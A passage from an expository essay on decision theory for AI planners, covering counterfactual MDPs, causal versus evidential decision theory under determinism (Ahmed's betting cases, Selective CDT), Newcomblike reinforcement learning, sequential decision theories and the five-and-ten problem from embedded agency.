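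Suppose again that the door in the four-square corridor is fully open with probability 0.4 and otherwise shut, and that the robot cannot see which. The causal planner pushes once and goes round if that fails, which is worth about −2.46. In the Counterfactual MDP, the robot instead compares worlds, and the world with the open door is worth −1 before costs. The difference is greater if the robot knows that the door is shut. The causal planner then gives the open door no weight and goes round, for −2.71, while the open door is still worth −1 in the Counterfactual MDP, so opening it is worth up to 1.71.

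This comparison fails when the robot can affect the door, because Lewis's dependency hypotheses must be independent of the agent's act. If the robot can ask its user to open the door, θ depends on whether it asks, so θ is part of the outcome and no longer a dependency hypothesis. The relevant hypotheses are now "if the robot asked, the user would open the door" and "if the robot asked, the door would stay shut".

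CDT can evaluate the request at this higher level. Suppose that the user would open the door with probability q, that asking costs c in either case, and that the robot sees the result before it sets off. Then

U(ask) = −q − 2.71(1 − q) − c
U(do not ask) = −2.71,

and the robot should ask if c is below 1.71q. A Counterfactual MDP corresponds to the case where q is 1 and the agent is certain to get the configuration it pays for. So choosing a configuration does not mean choosing which dependency hypothesis is true. It means choosing an act, given a hypothesis about what that act would bring about.

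This matters when requests are also evidence that the door is open. Suppose the robot's software tends to make requests when the caretaker is nearby, and the caretaker usually leaves the door unlocked. Requests would then be correlated with open doors even if nobody answered them. A planner that used the probability of an open door given a request would make requests that achieve nothing.

Causal decision theory evaluates only the options an agent has, so it leaves out a door that no available act could create. A Counterfactual MDP can still give that door a value.

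### What a planner must know about causal laws

Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, argues that a rational planner needs causal knowledge that standard decision theory takes for granted, and that no version of decision theory represents this knowledge satisfactorily. His main example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With Shaffer's utilities and an even chance that the egg is rotten, all three acts have an expected utility of 3.5.

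Shaffer then imagines a world with different laws, in which adding a rotten egg to five good ones makes a good omelet and six good eggs make a bad one. He values using the bowl at 3.5 and throwing the egg away at 4, and concludes that the cook should throw it away. But his utilities for the bowl are 2 and 6, which average 4, so the two acts tie. The laws still affect which acts are rational, because using the saucer is now worth only 2.5. The usual table of acts, states and outcomes contains an unstated assumption about the laws, as does an MDP with a given transition function.

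To make the assumption explicit, Shaffer adds the laws L to the formula. Each state s then contributes

P(s) × P(L) × u(o) × P([a and s and L] □→ o)

to the value of act a, where u(o) is the utility of outcome o. He argues that nobody has explained how to obtain the last factor.

The obvious suggestion is to use the conditional probability of the outcome given the rest. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, reviews his argument that this cannot work in general. Suppose that the probability of "if A, C" always equals P(C | A), whatever the agent has learned. For somebody who has learned C, the conditional then has probability 1, and for somebody who has learned not-C, it has probability 0. Its probability before learning either must be the average of the two,

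1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).

So P(C | A) would equal P(C) for every A and C, and nothing could be evidence for anything else.

Gibbard and Harper proved that the equality holds in the special case where performing an act is no evidence about the conditional. Shaffer rejects the proof because it relies on conditional excluded middle, which he thinks the example of Bizet and Verdi refutes. He also objects that imaging is only a pretended change of belief. To know its result, one would need to know what one would believe if one were certain of A, which is another counterfactual, and so on without end. Others treat conditionals as policies for revising beliefs and deny that they are true or false. Shaffer argues that conditionals would then have no probability of being true either.

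The objection to imaging seems mistaken, because filling in the table for the office door required only the original probabilities and a judgement about which worlds are closest, not facts about what anybody would believe. That judgement may be hard to justify, but it does not start a regress.

Savage had already answered the more basic worry. A cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet can treat this as part of the state, which gives four states instead of two. Suppose a six-egg omelet is worth 6, a five-egg omelet 5 and no omelet 0. The egg is rotten with probability 0.2, and r is the probability that a rotten egg would spoil the omelet, independent of whether this egg is rotten. If we set aside the saucer option, breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected value of 6(1 − 0.2r), and throwing it away has a value of 5. The cook should therefore use the bowl if r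 is below about 0.83. To choose rationally, the cook needs to know only whether r is above or below this figure, not whether a rotten egg would in fact spoil the omelet.

Shaffer considers Richard Jeffrey's version of this answer, which Jeffrey used to defend the evidential theory. Shaffer objects that Jeffrey's theory gives the wrong advice when acts are evidence about states. But the objection does not apply to Lewis's formula, because that formula uses the unconditional probability of each hypothesis. Shaffer also dismisses Lewis's version of CDT because he takes it to depend on imaging, but imaging does not appear in the formula.

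The expression Shaffer finds problematic is close to Lewis's. If the state and the laws are specified fully enough, they determine what the act would lead to, so the last factor is 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, whether one follows Stalnaker or Lewis on ties. Adding up the contributions for all combinations of states and laws then gives a sum over dependency hypotheses. If the laws are chancy, the chance of the outcome replaces the last factor.

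Shaffer is right that a planner needs some causal expectations to start with. Logic alone doesn't rule out that breaking an egg will turn it into gold or make it fly away. A planner with no view about which results were more likely would have no reason to prefer any act. Shaffer attributes the successes of decision theory in AI to designers who programmed the right causal knowledge into agents and then tested them in simple environments. Agents that learn by acting can acquire much of this knowledge themselves, but they still have to generalise from what they have observed to new cases.

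Shaffer himself recommends simple rules that require little deliberation. The best known is "Take the Best", from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. To judge which of two German cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If that cue separates the cities, the person decides on that basis, and if not, moves on to the next cue. In one variant, the person draws cues at random and learns from experience which work. Shaffer also cites research by Terry Connolly suggesting that people who are very unsure of the consequences often do best to act with little or no deliberation and see what happens.

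Such rules save time and can work well, but in the cities example no action changes anything, so a cue only has to correlate with size. An agent choosing an act also needs to know whether the act would cause the result. Among the staff who followed the light on the lock, pushing perfectly predicted getting through, but a robot that relied on this cue would push a locked door on most days. Shaffer acknowledges that simple rules work only in the environments where they developed. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that rules without a causal model will fail under some changes to the environment.

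## If you had chosen differently, would the laws have been different?

On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the past stays the same until shortly before the supposed event. This causes trouble if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time together fix what happens at every other time. Under determinism, if you took the stairs this morning, the laws and the state of the world ten million years ago guaranteed that you would. A world in which you took the lift must therefore have a different past or different laws.

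Many philosophers hold that people could choose freely even if determinism were true, a view known as compatibilism. On that view, someone in a deterministic world can still sensibly ask what would happen if they took the lift.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2021) presents the problem as a conflict between four claims, closely following a 2016 paper by Cian Dorr. Suppose you choose option a. A miracle, here, is any event that breaks an actual law of nature.

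1. If you had not chosen a, there would not have been a miracle.
2. If you had not chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had not chosen a, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would both have been true, so would anything that necessarily follows from them together.

Under determinism, every actual truth follows from the initial conditions and the laws. If neither would have been different had you chosen differently, every actual truth would still have been true, including that you chose a. Few people want to conclude this, because then nothing would depend on what anyone did.

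Lewis gives up the claim about miracles. In the closest world where you choose differently, a small miracle occurs just before the choice, such as the firing of a neuron that did not actually fire, and afterwards our laws hold again. The miracle violates our laws but not the laws of that world. Gallow objects that even a trivial choice would then bear on fundamental physics, since our best physical theories would have been false if you had decided not to read a certain paper.

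Dorr gives up the claim about initial conditions. On his view, if you had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, but the past would have been slightly different all the way back. Williamson and Sandgren report in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that Dorr finds this easier to accept because the differences would be tiny and would concern details hardly anyone tries to discover, such as the exact arrangement of atoms, whereas people devote their lives to finding the laws. Williamson and Sandgren reply that it still sounds odd to say that if I had dropped a cup, the early universe would have been different.

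Neither Lewis nor Dorr thinks the choice would cause the difference in the laws or the past. But the best-known versions of CDT use counterfactuals to evaluate acts, so even a difference that the choice does not cause can affect which acts they recommend.

### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has constructed two cases in which CDT appears to give bad advice for this reason. One is in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a preprint of an article he published in 2014. In it, Suzie must raise or lower her hand. She is certain that determinism is true, and she thinks she is free to do either. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand. If she raises her hand, she bets $1 on P at odds of 10 to 1. If she lowers it, she bets $10 on P at odds of 1 to 10.

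| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Whether P is true depends on the state of the world in the distant past, which Suzie cannot affect. If p is her probability for P, CDT gives

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Raising her hand is worth $9 more than lowering it, whatever p is. But if she raises it, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses, and a bookmaker who repeated the game could take as much money as he liked from anyone who followed CDT.

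Ahmed also describes the bets another way. On Lewis's account, Suzie could raise her hand and win only in a world with a miracle, which gives the following table.

| | The actual laws hold | The actual laws are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | −$1 | $10 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Here, raising her hand no longer does better in both columns. It amounts to a bet that the actual laws will fail, although Suzie is certain they will not.

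The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed gives two reasons why it counts more heavily against CDT. First, many people who have thought about Newcomb's problem would take both boxes, whereas everyone he told about Suzie's bets preferred to lower the hand. That included causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends raising it. Second, plenty of sensible people believe in determinism, while a perfect predictor is science fiction.

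The problem also arises without strict determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy, and a past state Q obtained in 20 percent of cases where people raise their hands and 80 percent of cases where they lower them. Raising pays $3 if Q obtained and costs $1 if not, while lowering pays $1 if Q obtained and costs $3 if not. CDT recommends raising because it is worth $2 more whether or not Q obtained. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, while people who lower them gain 20 cents.

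In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post on a chapter of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz suspects that the way the case is presented influences people's judgements. If the bookmaker settles the bet by looking at Suzie's hand, the payoff depends on what she does and not on the ancient past, so CDT recommends lowering it. The same is true if P is only the proposition that the past causes her to lower her hand, because she can make that false by raising it. A fair test would describe the relevant past states in physical terms, without mentioning her hand. In that version, Schwarz is inclined to think she should raise it, for the same reason that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So agreement about this case is less general than Ahmed's informal survey suggests.

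### Betting on the laws

Schwarz considers Ahmed's other case, published in 2013, the more serious challenge. As Williamson and Sandgren describe it, you are a scientist who is almost certain that a particular system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. You must end a paper by either endorsing or denying L, and you care only about being right.

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
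| Endorse L | Win | Lose |
| Deny L | Lose | Win |

You should clearly endorse L. But suppose L is true and you endorse it. On Lewis's account, if you had denied L, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and you would have been right to deny it. Now suppose L is true and you deny it. If you had endorsed it, L would again have been false, so you would still have been wrong.

Suppose your probability for L is 0.99, and let e be the probability that you endorse L if it is true. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Suppose also that if L is false, it would have been false whichever option you took.

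| Actual situation | Probability | Result if you endorsed L | Result if you denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you endorse it | 0.99e | Win | Win |
| L is true and you deny it | 0.99(1 − e) | Lose | Lose |
| L is false | 0.01 | Lose | Win |

With Gibbard and Harper's formula, endorsing L is worth 0.99e and denying it is worth 0.99e + 0.01. Denying L is better by 0.01, which is the probability that L is false. More evidence for L makes the difference smaller but never reverses it. A scientist who denied L for this reason would have a hard time defending the choice to colleagues. *Decision-making under determinism*, a 2014 post by Schwarz, points out that the scientist would have to say something like "I do believe L, but if I had endorsed it, it would have been false."

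Dorr's view avoids this result, because the laws would have been the same whatever you did. It also supports lowering the hand in Suzie's case, since P would have been false if she had raised it. But it goes wrong when the bet concerns the past. Gallow describes two decisions with the same payoffs. The proposition at stake in one is that no miracle ever occurs, and in the other that the universe began in a particular state c. In each case, you are certain that the proposition is true.

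| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You know that bet a will pay $10 and bet b only $1. But suppose Lewis is right and the bet is on miracles. If you take bet a, you get $10, but if you had taken bet b, there would have been a miracle and you would have got $11. If you take bet b, you get $1, but you would have got nothing from bet a. Whichever bet you take, bet b comes out $1 ahead. If Dorr is right, the same happens with the bet on the initial conditions.

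### Keeping the laws fixed

Williamson and Sandgren think the problem is with the counterfactuals, not CDT. Lewis's formula for CDT uses dependency hypotheses, and "L is true" and "L is false" seem natural candidates, since everyone agrees that a scientist's choice does not influence the laws. With these hypotheses, endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. Justifying them requires explaining why L would still have been true if you had chosen differently, and *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two explanations.

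One approach uses impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not be. Following the philosopher Daniel Nolan, Williamson and Sandgren suggest that the closest world where you deny L has the same laws and the same past as ours. Those laws and that past together guarantee that you endorse L, but in that world you deny it. They add that further impossibilities make a world less similar to ours. Otherwise, the closest world where you do not endorse L might be one where you also endorse it, and win.

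Many philosophers would rather avoid impossible worlds. Schwarz's 2014 post also asks how an agent should value an outcome that contains a contradiction. Williamson and Sandgren value an impossible world by the outcomes that hold in it, such as losing the bet. This is simple enough when the agent cares only about winning or losing, but it could be harder if the agent also cared about facts that contradict each other in that world.

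Williamson and Sandgren's other explanation is that the claim you endorse in the bet is "the actual world obeys L", where "the actual world" always refers to our world, even when we discuss others. If you had denied L, there might have been a miracle, but it would still be true of our world that it obeys L. They find this reading natural because scientists want to know the laws of this world, not those of whatever world would have existed if they had written a different conclusion.

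One difficulty with the second explanation is that "Our world obeys L" is true in every possible world or in none, so the explanation requires a theory of probability that allows uncertainty about such a proposition. A critic can also insist that the bet is on L itself. Williamson and Sandgren answer that this would not be a proper decision problem, because which dependency hypothesis was true would then depend on the act.

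Both explanations rescue the scientist but not Suzie. They make the truth of P independent of what she does, so CDT still recommends raising her hand. The second also creates a new problem. Suppose that a bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you do not actually take it. Nobody could win this bet. But if b is your probability that you will take it, CDT values it at

−10b + 100(1 − b) = 100 − 110b,

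and recommends it whenever b is below about 91 percent.

### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose a change to CDT for cases like these. In their example, Simone can bet on H, a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99 percent likely to be true. Betting wins her a $10,000 car if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. She knows that if H is true, H and the laws together determine that she will not bet. Under CDT, the bet has an expected value of about $9,900, although she could win the car only if the laws were different. They argue that the counterfactual "if H is true, I would win a car by betting" may be true but gives her no reason to bet.

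Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, leaves out any combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that the agent is certain would violate the actual laws. Let D be the proposition that one of the hypotheses excluded for act A is true. The value of A is then

U(A) = Σ P(K | not D) V(A and K),

summed over the dependency hypotheses K that remain. For Suzie, this removes winning $10 by raising her hand and losing $10 by lowering it. Raising it is worth −$1 and lowering it $1, so she should lower it. In ordinary decisions, and in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, nothing drops out and the theory agrees with CDT. Nothing drops out for the scientist either, who does not know what L determines, so that case still needs one of the earlier repairs.

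James Joyce has defended another response, that Suzie does not face a genuine decision because each state she considers already settles what she does. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case in which each of three hypotheses rules out only one of three acts.

| | P, which rules out A₁ | Q, which rules out A₂ | R, which rules out A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A₃ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

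The agent has a choice between two acts whichever hypothesis is true, so it is hard to deny that this is a decision. If the hypotheses are equally likely and the agent counts every outcome, A₁ is worth 33.3, and A₂ and A₃ are worth 6.7 each. But A₁ can only yield 0, and A₂ and A₃ are each certain to yield 10, which are the values Selective CDT gives them.

A difficulty arises when the agent is only nearly certain that the past determines her choice. Suppose Suzie is 99 percent sure that it does so in the way described, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it does not and that she gets one of the $10 outcomes. She should expect to lose 89 cents if she raises her hand and to gain 89 cents if she lowers it. But if only certainty justifies leaving out an outcome, she must now count all four, and according to the theory she should raise her hand. Sandgren and Williamson also consider leaving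 out outcomes that very probably violate the laws, or outcomes that the agent knows would violate them. A probability threshold looks arbitrary, and a test based on knowledge requires an account of when an agent has that knowledge. They do not choose between these options.

In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Many causal decision theorists regard that recommendation as the whole point of the theory. If the predictor calculates your choice from the past and the laws, and you are certain of this, then taking both boxes and finding the million would violate the laws, as would taking one box and finding nothing. With these outcomes excluded, taking one box gets you $1,000,000 and taking both gets you $1,000.

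Boris Kment has proposed a revision with a similar effect. On his view, an agent should judge an act by what happens in possible worlds that match ours in everything the choice does not causally affect, and should assume, while evaluating the act, that such worlds exist. When Suzie considers raising her hand, she therefore assumes that she can do so with the past and the laws as they are. This means assuming that P is false, in which case she loses $1.

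Adam Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory that evaluates acts by supposing that the agent performs them can both recommend endorsing a well-supported deterministic theory and always recommend taking both boxes. The conflict arises when the predictor calculates the agent's choice from the past and the laws. If supposing a different choice keeps the laws fixed, it changes the past, including the facts the predictor relied on, and taking one box looks better. If it keeps the past fixed, it changes the laws, and the scientist has a reason to deny L.

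### Fixing each one, but not both together

Gallow accepts that the laws would not have been different and that the initial conditions would not have been different, but rejects the fourth claim, which allows one to combine such facts. Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with structural causal models. One model contains your choice of bet, whether there is a miracle and how much you win. The choice does not influence whether there is a miracle, so there is still no miracle when one changes the choice. Another model replaces the miracle with the initial conditions, which also stay the same. CDT then recommends bet a in both decisions.

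A causal model requires that every combination of its variables' values be possible, but if the initial conditions are the same and there is no miracle, you must choose a. No single model can therefore include the choice, the miracle and the initial conditions, so Gallow's theory does not settle whether there would have been either a miracle or different initial conditions if you had chosen differently.

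This leaves a gap when a bet concerns both. Suppose bet a pays $10 if the initial conditions are c and no miracle ever occurs, and $0 otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if both are true and $11 otherwise. Gallow's theory gives no recommendation, even if you are certain that both are true.

Gallow argues that it is unclear what you should do, because two facts can each be outside your control while their combination is not. For example, if you leave a coin unflipped, it lands neither heads nor tails. You could have made that false by flipping the coin, even though you cannot choose to make it land heads or choose to make it land tails. The example refutes the general principle that facts outside your control are also outside your control in combination. It gives less support to the claim that a person who is certain of getting $10 from one bet and $1 from the other has no clear reason to prefer the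 first.

*Decision-making under determinism* gives a related example that is also a problem for EDT. Suppose you have excellent evidence for the laws L and for a proposition about the past which, together with L, entails that you will lower your arm. Lowering your arm signals that you accept both propositions, and raising it signals that you reject their conjunction. You want to signal the truth. If you raise your arm, at least one of the propositions must be false, so you are certain to be right, whereas if you lower it, you are only very likely to be right. EDT therefore recommends rejecting a conjunction for which you have excellent evidence. Ahmed defends EDT as a theory that gives Suzie the right advice, but it does not give the right advice for every bet of this kind.

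Another approach starts from the fact that counterfactuals can be read in different ways, depending on what one holds fixed in a given context. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara argues that classic CDT pays too little attention to this variation.

A theory that lets counterfactuals depend on context could hold the laws fixed when a bet is about the laws, and hold the past fixed when a bet is about the past. It would then need a rule for choosing the context for each decision, and that rule could not simply be to pick whichever context gives the intuitive answer. A bet on both the past and the laws would still be a problem, because no possible world in which you choose differently has both the same past and the same laws.

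Schwarz leans towards a less ambitious answer. In his preferred version of CDT, an agent evaluates an act by supposing that it performs the act, and he suggests that this operation may be undefined for the propositions in Ahmed's cases. There would then be no fact about what Suzie or the scientist should do. CDT would therefore not imply that a scientist should endorse a well-confirmed theory, even though Schwarz regards that as clearly the right choice.

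### Is counterfactual decision theory a separate theory?

If the past can depend on a choice counterfactually but not causally, a decision theory that uses counterfactuals may not be a theory about causes. Brian Hedden (2023) argues that counterfactual decision theory is better than CDT, and that the two differ in cases of overdetermination (where an outcome has more than one sufficient cause), in cases where one thing constitutes another, and in deterministic worlds.

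Ahmed gives an example of the first kind of difference, though it is strictly a case of pre-emption. An assassin knows that an equally good backup will shoot if and only if the assassin does not. If the assassin shoots, the shot causes the victim's death, but the victim would have died anyway. An assassin who now wants the victim to live therefore gains nothing by not shooting. Gallow's example of constitution is someone who plays poker and thereby plays cards. If they had not played cards, they would not have played poker, but playing cards does not cause them to play poker. In both examples, counterfactual dependence seems a better guide than causation to what an act achieves.

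Gallow replies that Hedden is defending CDT under another name. Hedden's preferred formula is that of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper. Lewis's dependency hypotheses also consist of counterfactuals, and Joyce wrote that to evaluate an act is to ask what would happen if one performed it. Even Skyrms, who distrusted counterfactuals, analysed them in terms of chances and on that basis accepted a counterfactual version of his own theory. According to Gallow, the founders agreed on using counterfactuals but disagreed about which ones to use and how much these settle.

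This is good evidence about what the founders meant by "causal", so the assassin and the card player do not count against their theories. Determinism differs from those cases because the choice of counterfactuals changes the advice. Suzie should lower her hand if the theory uses Dorr's counterfactuals and raise it if the theory uses Lewis's. Ahmed denies that a theory with Dorr's counterfactuals should be called "causal". Schwarz would prefer such a theory to EDT, but doubts that it captures the point of CDT, because nothing good happens as a result of Suzie's lowering her hand. Even if everyone agreed on which theories to call "causal", they would still disagree about what Suzie should do.

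### Physical laws and local dynamics

Reasoning with a Counterfactual MDP also involves supposing different dynamics, but one supposes them directly, and somebody may be able to bring them about, perhaps at the planner's request. In Ahmed's cases, the agent supposes that it makes a different choice, and the laws or the past then have to differ to allow that choice, though nobody changes them.

The word "dynamics" can also mean either a transition function or the laws of physics. A transition function describes what happens in a particular place under particular conditions, such as a corridor with a shut door. The same laws of physics stop a robot at a shut door and let it roll through an open doorway, so a user who opens the door changes the robot's transition function without breaking any law. If the model's state includes the door's position, a single transition function covers both cases,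 and what was a rule in the model without the door's position becomes a fact about the current state.

Determinism applies to the user too, so if they actually left the door shut, a world in which they opened it has a different past or contains a miracle. The same is true of a world in which somebody strikes Goodman's match. But this doesn't change the value of the open door. The robot's rewards in the four-square corridor depend only on how long it takes to reach the office, so it gets −1 whether the user's hand moved because of a miracle in one neuron or because of a slightly different past. Ahmed's cases are difficult because their payoffs depend on the laws or past states that have to differ when the agent supposes a different choice.

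The definition of a Counterfactual MDP does not require a configuration to be physically possible. A designer could include a world in which the robot passes through a shut steel door. In the four-square corridor, this world would have the same transition function as the world with an open door, and the planner would give both a value of −1. The designer must rely on their own knowledge of doors and steel to tell which of the two worlds someone could bring about.

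## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

In an MDP, the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, but not on the policy that produced the action. If a robot pushes a door, the door opens with the same probability whether the robot always pushes or decided this time by tossing a coin. The Bellman equation relies on this assumption because it assigns each action a value without accounting for how often the agent takes it.

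The assumption fails when something in the environment responds to what the agent tends to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. The results would probably favour careful driving, with fewer accidents for slightly longer journeys. But if cars of this type always drove carefully, other drivers would learn to cut in front of them, as people have already done with timid self-driving cars. Journeys would then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit would disappear. The experiment misses this effect because it only tests careful driving when other drivers don't know to expect it.

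### When the world responds to the policy

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards can also depend on the policy π. The simplest example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor foresees the probability p that the agent takes only the closed box, and fills that box with probability p. If the closed box is worth 10 when full and the transparent box is worth 5, the two actions have these average rewards:

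one box: 10p
both boxes: 10p + 5.

Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is. But the value of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p is 1. The best policy therefore always takes the worse action. It also violates the Bellman equation for the best value, since the policy is worth 10 while the best single action, given that policy, is worth 15.

Many learning programs estimate the return from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available to an agent that follows it. Otherwise the estimates would eventually be higher for some other action, and the policy would shift toward that action. In this version of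 Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a program whose policy converges gets 5 instead of 10.

In the usual version of the problem, where the predictor foresees each individual choice with 99 percent accuracy, an agent that learns from its winnings came to the opposite conclusion and took one box. Average winnings in that version depend only on the action, and an ordinary MDP can represent the game. Here the predictor foresees only the agent's probabilities, so an agent that takes one box 95 percent of the time finds the closed box full equally often whichever action it takes. Bell and colleagues consider this more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities without being able to foresee each random choice. The agent must also keep exploring to learn to take both boxes. If it stops trying the other action, it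 can settle on one box because it never finds out that taking both pays more.

Some programs never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in one of the cities after predicting the traveller's policy. If surviving is worth 10 and the traveller stays with probability p, the policy is worth 20p(1 − p). The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5, while always staying and always fleeing are both worth 0. An MDP, by contrast, always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. A program that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, apart from rare exploration, cannot settle on tossing a coin.

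A program that only gradually increases its preference for the better-looking action can settle on a policy in some problems. When Bell and colleagues made meeting Death in Aleppo worth 5 instead of 0, such programs reliably found the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, if they increased their preferences slowly enough. But the same paper describes a problem with three actions in which such programs almost surely never settle. A ratifiable policy exists whenever the probabilities and rewards vary continuously with the policy, but learning can push a program away from it.

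A program that estimates the value of whole policies instead of single actions avoids the failure in Newcomb's problem, because it can learn that always taking one box is worth 10. But there are many more policies than actions, and Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this approach is.

Another approach uses infra-Bayesian agents, which work with sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst case, much like the robust planner in the corridor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states that neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists would dispute this, since their diagram already shows the forecast and the choice as effects of the agent's character.

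An environment can depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history with every reward changed to 0. The real agent gets a reward of 1 if it takes the same action as the copy and −1 otherwise. It is therefore rewarded for ignoring rewards, but an agent that starts ignoring them because doing so earns rewards is still responding to rewards.

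### Causal and evidential decisions in sequence

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) adapts the two theories to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. A hidden state, such as an infection or the contents of a box, can influence both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's model gives every action the agent could take a probability above zero, so that the agent can condition on taking it.

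To predict its next observation, the agent averages over the hidden states. If h is the history so far and a is the next action, it can weight each hidden state in three ways:

action-evidential: P(s | h, a)
policy-evidential: P(s | h, a, and the rest of the policy)
causal: P(s | h).

All three agents treat their past actions as evidence. The action-evidential agent also treats its next action as evidence, and the policy-evidential agent adds the actions it plans to take later. Everitt and colleagues prove that a fourth theory, in which the agent sets its whole policy by intervention, gives the same predictions as setting only the next action, because setting later actions provides no evidence about the hidden state.

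Their example of the difference between the evidential agents is a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. Petting a kitten is enjoyable and harmless, but it is evidence of infection. Suppose that half of all people are infected, and that 80 percent of infected people and 20 percent of the others pet any kitten they meet. An agent that counts its policy as evidence can lower its estimated probability of infection to 20 percent as soon as it plans not to pet a kitten it is sure to meet. For an agent that counts only its next action, the estimate stays at 50 percent until it meets the kitten. In the version that Everitt and colleagues worked out, the agent can first pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite. The policy-evidential agent does not pay the doctor, because its plan not to pet any kittens has already lowered its estimate.

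| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite, with a doctor available | Sees the doctor, does not pet | Skips the doctor, does not pet | Sees the doctor, pets |
| Newcomb's problem, with a contract on offer before the prediction | Refuses the contract, takes one box | Refuses the contract, takes one box | Signs the contract, takes one box |
| Newcomb's problem, with a chance to look into the closed box | Does not look, takes one box | Does not look, takes one box | Does not care about looking, takes both |

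The contract costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs because signing will influence the prediction. It usually ends up with $700,000, far more than the $1,000 it would otherwise expect but less than the $1 million that evidential agents usually get without a contract. The chance to look in the box reveals a weakness of evidential agents. They turn down this free information because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside.

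Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get, and conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is good enough. Causal agents lose money in Newcomb's problem, and evidential agents miss out on petting harmless kittens. The causal theory also depends on a modelling choice that observations can't determine. A designer can move all the uncertainty from the hidden state to later chance events without changing the probability of any history the agent could observe. This doesn't change how the evidential agents act, but it makes the causal agent choose the same actions as the action-evidential agent.

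All three agents have beliefs about their own actions, but none of their models contains the agent's program. If such an agent plays a game against a copy of itself, the copy must make the same choice, because it runs the same program on the same input. The causal diagram omits this connection because neither choice causes the other.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) studies agents that are part of the environment they reason about and can reason about themselves. In its simplest example of the difficulties this causes, an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent can work out from its own program that it will take the $10, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $5, so it cannot compare the options by conditioning on each one.

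An agent that relies on proofs can do worse and take the $5. Imagine two programs, each of which can refer to the text of both. The universe, U, pays out whatever the agent, A, takes:

if A = 10, return 10
if A = 5, return 5.

The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

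This expectation fails because of two facts about logic. First, in the logic these proofs use, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Second, by Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Now let S be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
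2. The agent, given enough time, finds a proof with x greater than y, so it returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. Since the agent does not return 10, "A = 10" is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. The agent's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 5, because they use only the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
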